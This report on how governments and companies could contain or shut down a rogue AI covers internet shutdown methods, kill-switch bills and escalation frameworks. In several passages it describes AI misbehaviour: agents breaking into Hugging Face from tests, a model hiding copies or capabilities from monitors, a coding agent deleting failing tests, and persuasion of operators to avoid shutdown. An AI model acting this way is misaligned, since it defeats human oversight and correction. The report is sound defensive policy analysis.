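The electromagnetic pulse could easily do more harm to people than to the AI. Large data centres tend to be in buildings that block it, but power lines run long distances in the open, and a slower part of the pulse can do catastrophic damage to the grid. People would lose electricity and communications when they needed both to fight the AI. Data centres whose generators survived could keep running, as they do in an ordinary power cut, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover before people did.

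Using the pulse would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Warning them could prevent this, but it would take time, and the option's main attraction is that one country can use it quickly. If officials knew which buildings to hit, they could cut the power there instead. Vermeer therefore doubts that the pulse is a viable option.

### Turning off the internet

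An internet shutdown would be meant to stop copies of the AI from spreading further and working together, but it would not destroy any of them. Vermeer considers three ways to carry out a shutdown, which a government could combine.

One way to stop an AI that has spread across the world is to disrupt the routes that data takes. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. A few very large networks, the Tier 1 providers, form its backbone. If they all withdrew their announcements at once, other networks would lose the routes they use to send data, and nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. Automatic systems might also detect the withdrawals and reverse them.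 The US government might still be able to cut the country off from the rest of the world, even if it controlled only the American providers.

A government could instead attack the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. The system depends on 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. This may be the easiest method to carry out, because only twelve organisations run the servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many computers store recent answers, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. People would then struggle to find websites, but an AI could keep a list of numerical addresses and use them directly, as even an ordinary program can.

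The most thorough method is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Vermeer argues that disconnecting everything would be physically impossible in the time available, but that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work.

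Even a partial shutdown could slow an AI's spread, because copying its weights takes much longer on a slow connection. But a page of instructions sent from one copy to another is only about five kilobytes, and would arrive in a fraction of a second even at 10 megabits a second. A partial shutdown is therefore much better at delaying new copies than at stopping existing ones from cooperating.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of factories and utilities. Copies of the AI already inside a data centre could keep running and use its internal network. People would still have to find and delete these copies, and organise the search without the internet.

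### Sending programs after the AI

The third option is to release programs that attack the rogue AI on the computers it has taken over. Vermeer describes two hypothetical kinds.

The first, digital vermin, would break into computers, copy themselves and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would have to keep rewriting their own code to survive the AI's attempts to delete them. They would also take processing power from the computers' owners, so a hospital's systems might slow down along with the AI's. Ideally the vermin would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first.

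A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while still obeying people. Vermeer suspects no system could do both, because the restrictions that keep it obedient might make it lose. It would, however, have a large advantage in computing power, since it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on hacked machines. If the hunter/killer AI also escaped control, people would face two rogue systems.

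Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative. He suggests starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet to contain whatever is left, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the options can interfere with one another. An internet shutdown would make it harder for a hunter/killer AI to reach new machines, and a pulse could damage the data centres it runs on.

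These prospects are poor partly because Vermeer considered only options that the United States would carry out alone and at once. This excluded everything that governments could arrange together beforehand. He thinks such arrangements would make other responses possible, with many countries and regions acting quickly on the machines within their reach.

### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, has since proposed a framework for deciding how drastic a response should be. Its first stage, containment, can target five things an AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but might survive in one region with fewer. The second stage removes the threat.

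The framework has three classes of severity, each with different measures for adversaries and for accidents.

| Class | Response to an adversary | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Watch more closely, isolate the system, deploy AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve the next step |
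| 1: significant restrictions | Divide or shut down networks, deny the AI computing power, coordinate with other countries | Regulators order emergency shutdowns, divide national networks and restrict computing |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production | Several countries shut systems down together and cut the links between them |

A Class 0 response disrupts at most a single data centre. OpenAI's response in July, when it stopped its own tests, was at this level. A Class 2 response could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent threat to humanity's control of its future.

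Against an adversary, officials would escalate step by step, an idea he borrows from nuclear strategy. Each step would need approval from a higher level of government. Companies could now install the circuit breakers he recommends for accidents, with little political difficulty. Preparing to escalate against an adversary is harder because officials would need national-security powers.

How far officials have to escalate depends partly on when they start. A highly capable AI that has just escaped still relies on a few machines that people can identify, and cutting those off may be enough. Once it has spread to consumer devices, Class 1 measures may miss it, because they depend on the authorities being able to reach the infrastructure it uses. A swarm of much weaker agents could be just as hard to remove if it had spread widely enough.

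The framework does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what is happening. This is a serious gap because a Class 2 shutdown requires near certainty, which Gruetzemacher doubts officials could reach quickly. He suggests that critical infrastructure operators may need standing instructions to shut down their systems if they lose contact with their superiors. But an ordinary communications failure could then black out a country, and he accepts elsewhere that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at this level because a false alarm would do so much harm.

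### Why the AI could come back

An AI can survive even if containment succeeds completely. Servers may reload the same software when the power returns, and the AI may have hidden copies of itself beforehand.

An AI can also be contained without being switched off. It might keep running on machines that have lost their outside connections, and try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. If it escaped again, it would know more about how people respond than it did the first time.

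Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until specialists have checked them. He would also save Vermeer's hunter/killer AI for this stage, because it would probably work too slowly to contain an emergency. With the networks down, somebody might have to install it on each isolated group of machines.

The surest solution is never to lift containment completely. A government could restore electricity but leave the networks off, or replace the network equipment and computers altogether. Gruetzemacher thinks either is unlikely unless the incident had come close to destroying civilisation. A hidden AI would have strong reason to stay quiet, and after weeks without a sign of it, people would badly want their internet back.

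### Making a shutdown affordable

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a class of containment when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the containment would do. Taken literally, this rule could make governments wait too long, because an AI quietly preparing a takeover may have done little damage so far. The rule works better if officials compare the damage a shutdown would do with the damage they expect from the incident.

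Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down a country's networks would cost $100 billion and a suspected rogue AI would do $1 trillion of damage if left alone. If the shutdown is sure to work, it is worth ordering once officials think there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real. If stores of food and medicine and manual backups for essential services reduce the cost of the shutdown to $40 billion, the threshold falls to 4%. If the shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, these thresholds double to 20% and 8%.

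Preparation therefore lets leaders order a shutdown earlier, on weaker evidence, when the AI has had less time to spread. This means they will sometimes act on a false alarm, but because they have prepared, each mistake will do less harm. Gruetzemacher thinks food is a good place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Food stores would also be useful after a war or a large cyberattack.

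He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. This is more speculative, because deterrence works only on an AI that weighs its chances and has something to lose. He notes that an AI that expects to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

### Plans and limits set in advance

Governments will have little time to agree on a plan during an emergency. In RAND's European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow to keep up with the crisis, and that specific, practical information for the organisations most exposed was more useful than broad warnings.

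Somani and colleagues want AI developers to write procedures for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. They also want quick, flexible containment measures, and want governments to track computing resources to help officials find the machines they might need to shut down. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

A plan also needs to specify what would trigger it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade the warning signs of a loss of control on a scale that goes up to Level 5. At Level 3, several incidents in systems already in use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so an order to contain the AI would have to come at Level 3 or 4, while some doubt remained.

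*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests a financial threshold for national importance of about $1.4 billion in losses, adapted from a US government risk assessment. The threshold helps classify incidents afterwards, but nobody can add up the losses in the first hour.

Their practical advice is to limit what an AI could do if it went wrong. Before deploying an AI, an organisation should decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or a military system, and work out how a failure might spread to other systems. It should then give the AI only the tools and permissions the task requires. For example, an agent that summarises hospital records needs to read them, but not to edit them or browse the internet. An AI with fewer ways to reach other computers is also less likely to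 become a global problem.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to gradually remove these limits. They argue that some AI systems will eventually have enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe if anything goes wrong, and that from then on "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss of control forever, because even an AI with the right goals can malfunction.

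Over unlimited time, at least one loss of control is close to a mathematical certainty, so what matters is how fast the risk accumulates. If each deployment had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of control, 1,000 deployments would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. If the chance per deployment were 1 in 10,000, that figure would be under 10%. Limits on access are therefore worth having even if they only postpone the problem, particularly if people use the time to prepare.

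### Hardening the systems an AI would attack

Some researchers think good security could restrain even a superintelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome, such as those set by physics and information theory. They hope to slow the AI down and force it into actions that people would notice, though they don't expect perfect protection.

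One example is the one-time pad, a code that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it. Suppose the message is a single digit, 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "keep running". The sender and receiver have secretly tossed a coin, and if it came up heads, the sender swaps the digit. However clever it is, an AI that intercepts a 1 cannot tell which order it stands for without stealing the record of the coin toss, because the digit is as likely to have been swapped as not.

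But secrecy alone does not protect a shutdown order. An AI in control of the line could swap the digit without being able to read it, turning "shut down" into "keep running". The sender would also need a second secret code that reveals tampering, and the machines should stop if the line is cut.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, infected machines with no internet connection. The post also argues that upgrades could take years and would have to cover an enormous range of things, including weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. An AI might also invent a weapon that nobody had thought to defend against.

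The first objection is only partly right. The post counts cryptography as broken because an attacker can manipulate the people who hold the keys, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to push the AI towards manipulating people, because persuasion can fail and the target may report it. The amount of work is a stronger objection. No country could protect everything on that list quickly, so the equipment needed for a shutdown should be among its first priorities. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power stations keep a manual shutdown that nobody can bypass through a network, and require two people with physical credentials to restart them.

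The danger of persuasion is another reason to let one person stop the machines but require several to restart them. The post recalls an informal experiment from more than a decade ago in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and often won. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one operator, independently of the others. If five operators must all agree to a restart, its chance of persuading them all is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. But if all five must agree to a shutdown, the AI can block it by persuading just one of them, and its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

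## Who may order a shutdown: laws and company rules

People may refuse to switch off an AI system that earns money and that others rely on, even when no AI is trying to persuade them to keep it running. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore let a government official order the shutdown. The most detailed one would give US officials real power over the largest AI companies, but it would do little about copies of AI systems that those companies don't control.

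### Would anyone press the button?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days. Steve Newman drew a lesson about shutdown from this soon afterwards in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, published in Second Thoughts. The board had the power to remove Altman and used it, but reversed its decision under pressure. Senior employees had been about to receive millions of dollars each from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale appeared to be off without him.

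Newman expects similar pressure on anyone who tries to shut down a misbehaving AI. A shutdown would hurt customers and shareholders at once, while nobody would see the disaster it prevented. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove the delay right. Leaders also put off drastic decisions in the hope of better information. The mayor of New Orleans resisted a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people didn't get out.

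A developer can also have good commercial reasons to keep running a model that the public would want stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown would cost the developer $1 billion and a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $5 billion before going bankrupt. If nobody else loses much from the shutdown, the public is better off with it once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%, but the developer is better off only once the chance exceeds 20%. When the chance is between 1% and 20%, somebody other than the developer has to make the decision.

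One of Newman's readers objected that the board failed because it had no good reason for the dismissal, and that people would accept a shutdown if there were a good reason for it. The board did explain itself badly, as Newman says, but early evidence against an AI may also be hard to explain. The OpenAI staff who saw a genuine warning in June 2026 let the test continue. The company stopped its tests within about a day of the July alert, so developers do sometimes act quickly. But those tests had no paying customers, so the case is little evidence of whether a company would switch off its main product.

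Newman wants an independent body, probably part of the government, to make the decision to shut down an AI system. He compares this role to that of a range safety officer, who can destroy an off-course rocket without asking the people who built it. He also wants clear criteria, a switch that works everywhere at once and regular rehearsals. He thinks critical services should not depend on advanced AI at all, and that no single model should become "too big to fail".

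### An earlier law and a vetoed bill

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can safely halt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. The requirement protects the people affected by a particular system. If an employer stops its own recruitment software, every other copy of the underlying model keeps running.

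California's legislature passed a broader requirement the same year. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their biggest customers. The bill did not give any official direct power to order a shutdown.

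Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of how risky a system's use was.

Newsom returned to the idea after the incidents of summer 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes his executive order of 18 September as a revival of parts of the vetoed bill. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but does not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

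### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a more specific proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether.

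The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
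- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the bill, a system only has to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished could arguably qualify. An official could therefore usually find an incident. The main limit on officials is that their response must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

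In another respect the bill may be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (staged attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses) or other structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face came out of what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls "internal cybersecurity evaluations", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment once they were inside another company's servers. The bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the drafters can't have had this case in mind. They should now settle whether the exclusion covers such attacks, because most of the known break-ins began in tests.

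The bill sets no deadline in hours for a shutdown. The company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has obeyed, and the department must then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the Secretary considers the request, which counts as denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

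A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and stay open. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

The bill does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency. It also forgives a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the bill would let a company whose switch failed during a crisis repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. The department would publish standards for shutting a model down, but they would be voluntary, and their deadline falls three months after that of the rule requiring the switch.

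### California's recommendations

California Governor Newsom's panel of four experts included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and law at Johns Hopkins University. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions two ideas under consideration: placing independent reviewers inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models.

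California published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that companies should develop verified protocols for containing their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost (2026) reports in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

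| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| On what finding | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | There is an emergency and the company refuses to act |
| What would stop | Anything from one account to the whole system | The dangerous model |
| How fast | As soon as practicable | Immediately |
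| Test of the switch | None beforehand, but an audit after an order | Developers demonstrate that it works |

The value of a demonstration depends on who judges it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which can choose whether to keep working with them. An auditor paid to certify an off switch would feel the same pressure. The panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. A good demonstration would also be unannounced, because a company that knows the date can prepare a version of the model that is easy to stop.

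Safety advocates have praised the recommendations. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI commends the detailed guidance on shutdown powers. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or act under his existing powers.

### Where the proposals stand

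As of early December 2026, neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor California's plan is law. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Representative Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the next Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. When Lieu's bill appeared in July, Roll Call (2026) noted that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI.

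It also has competitors. Feldgoise and colleagues count Senate Bill 5417 and a House bill by the Republican Tom Kean Jr. among the recent proposals to require kill switches. McEachran reports that Kean introduced his bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 24 September and said that people must "remain in control of complex artificial intelligence systems". The Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complains that nobody can see the agents already loose in computer networks or verify who built them. Until somebody can do both, a shutdown order would be of little use against such an agent.

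Two more proposals appeared in November, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk managers. Three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses. Bureau of AI says the three members intend the SAFE AI Act as a minimum, so states could add stronger rules. A company might then face shutdown orders from both the federal government and a state such as California.

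### Britain's refusal

The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the decision and gives the main argument in its headline: superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

A British order can't stop a model that runs in Virginia. China had the same problem in the AI Futures Project game where it wanted to halt AI development and the United States didn't. British shutdown powers would still be useful, because an escaped agent could rent machines in a British data centre, and the government could also order network companies to block a dangerous service. The limited reach of British law is a much stronger objection to a British ban on building superintelligence, which would leave other countries free to build it.

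### Vague triggers

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who would give the order and lists what would be shut off. It is harder to define when a shutdown would be justified. Bureau of AI makes a similar complaint about California's term "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger", which depend on judgement and can't be measured.

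More exact triggers would not necessarily be better. Lieu's bill sets an exact threshold of $100 million, but that is of little use early in an attack, as is the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues suggest. The bill's other triggers concern what the AI does, such as interfering with a shutdown, which staff might see happen. These triggers would work better if the Secretary published examples in advance of what counts and what doesn't.

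Supporters reply that without a law, even an imperfect one, the government has to improvise. In an article arguing for his bill, Lieu cites the June order that led Anthropic to disable two models. The Commerce Department used an export control, which he calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". It had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected customers worldwide. His bill would let the government start with milder measures, such as suspending some accounts. But the June order shows that the government can already stop a cooperative company's model, so a new law would mainly add precision and a right of appeal.

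### Misuse of the switch

One of the milder options in Lieu's bill carries its clearest danger of abuse. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as at risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An official could try to use a real incident as a pretext for cutting off a critic or an opposing campaign. The bill's proportionality requirement should prevent this, but only the company can appeal, and it may not want a fight over one customer.

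It would also be hard for the public to judge whether an order was justified. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Orders also have no expiry date. A time limit of, say, two weeks, which a judge could extend, would make abuse harder without slowing the first response.

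Attackers might also want control of the switch. Criminals could threaten to turn off a model that hospitals use, and a hostile government could turn it off during a war. Requiring several officials to approve an order protects against such attacks but makes a genuine order easier to block.

Suppose three officials have keys to the switch, and an intruder has a 10% chance of gaining control of each one, independently of the others.

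| Officials needed for a shutdown | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance that an intruder can block a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The best rule depends on how much harm a false shutdown would do. One person should be able to suspend a single test, since restarting it is easy. For a model that runs essential services, requiring two of three officials to agree is a more sensible compromise. The figures are too optimistic if one break-in gives an intruder control of all three officials' computers, so the officials should not share a network.

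Supporters of Lieu's bill think it would also benefit companies. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. If he is right about the market, companies have a reason to build good shutdown switches even without a law. Another supporter quoted in the release gives the better argument for legislation, saying that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

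### What the companies have promised

AI companies have written rules for how their models should respond to a shutdown. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept being shut down. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, tells the model not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge to shut it down, though it may say it disagrees. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models not to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, covers the risk that a misaligned model might interfere when its operators try to shut it down.

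These rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but training may not produce that behavior. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the most reliable at stopping for an order they could verify. The written rules may have helped, but the models tested also differ in size, training and many other respects.

Even if a model accepts shutdown, someone still has to order it. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' public documents give less detail about this step. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious activity is the most concrete promise, but it applies to OpenAI's own agents. Pausing ChatGPT would take much more resolve.

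The companies have been more willing to ask for regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release. It also calls for layered safeguards to preserve human control, and for better preparation for when safeguards fail. Lost Coast Outpost reports that an Anthropic executive welcomed California's recommendations for advancing the debate on issues such as independent evaluation. Independent evaluators might discover that an off switch doesn't work, but a company can more easily support evaluation than agree to let an official turn off its product.

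### Which conditions the laws would meet

The proposals help most with the second condition of a successful shutdown, that someone with authority decides to order it. Unlike the developer, an official doesn't lose revenue when a model stops. But businesses that rely on the model would complain to the official as loudly as to the developer, and ordering a needless shutdown could end the official's career. Newman's range safety officer has an easier decision, because no customers want an errant rocket to keep flying.

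These rules do less to help people notice a problem. Lieu's bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and California's panel wants to cut the state's current limit for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Either deadline is far too slow to stop an agent that can copy its weights in two hours. A reporting rule has no effect until the company knows about the incident, and OpenAI didn't know for days that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

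In many cases, Lieu's bill would not let officials give orders to the people who control the machines. In the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm runs a rogue agent on machines in a rented data centre. The developer is big enough for the bill to apply but doesn't control those machines. The firm does, but it probably earns less than $500 million from the system. The data centre's owner rents out space and doesn't offer an AI system. Officials would therefore have nobody useful to order under the bill, and would have to rely on the weak powers they already have over electricity. An order to the developer also could not recall weights that it had published or that a thief had taken.

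The Secretary could narrow this gap, because the department may revise each year which companies and systems the bill covers. OpenAI wants governments to require the services that host models, and the businesses that use them, to secure the systems they control. A law that required those businesses to stop a model on request would reach more of the machines. Stopping models on machines abroad would still require agreements with other governments.

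Somebody has to remove the cause of a shutdown before the model restarts, or the problem can return. Lieu's bill would require companies to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators find out what went wrong. It doesn't specify what a company must prove before switching the model back on. Companies can restart even harmless systems by mistake. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users taught it to write offensive messages, and Newman recalls that the company accidentally turned it back on a week later.

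The last condition is that people can cope without the system. In writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may have the same fault, so a backup from another developer would be safer. After an order, the company would have to warn its users as far as practicable, but the bill does not require users to prepare. Bureau of AI advises them to work out how each important AI system can be disabled, how long that takes and what else would stop working, and then to practise. A hospital could ignore this advice without breaking any rule in the bill, and the risk to its patients would then give the Secretary a strong reason to leave a suspect model running.
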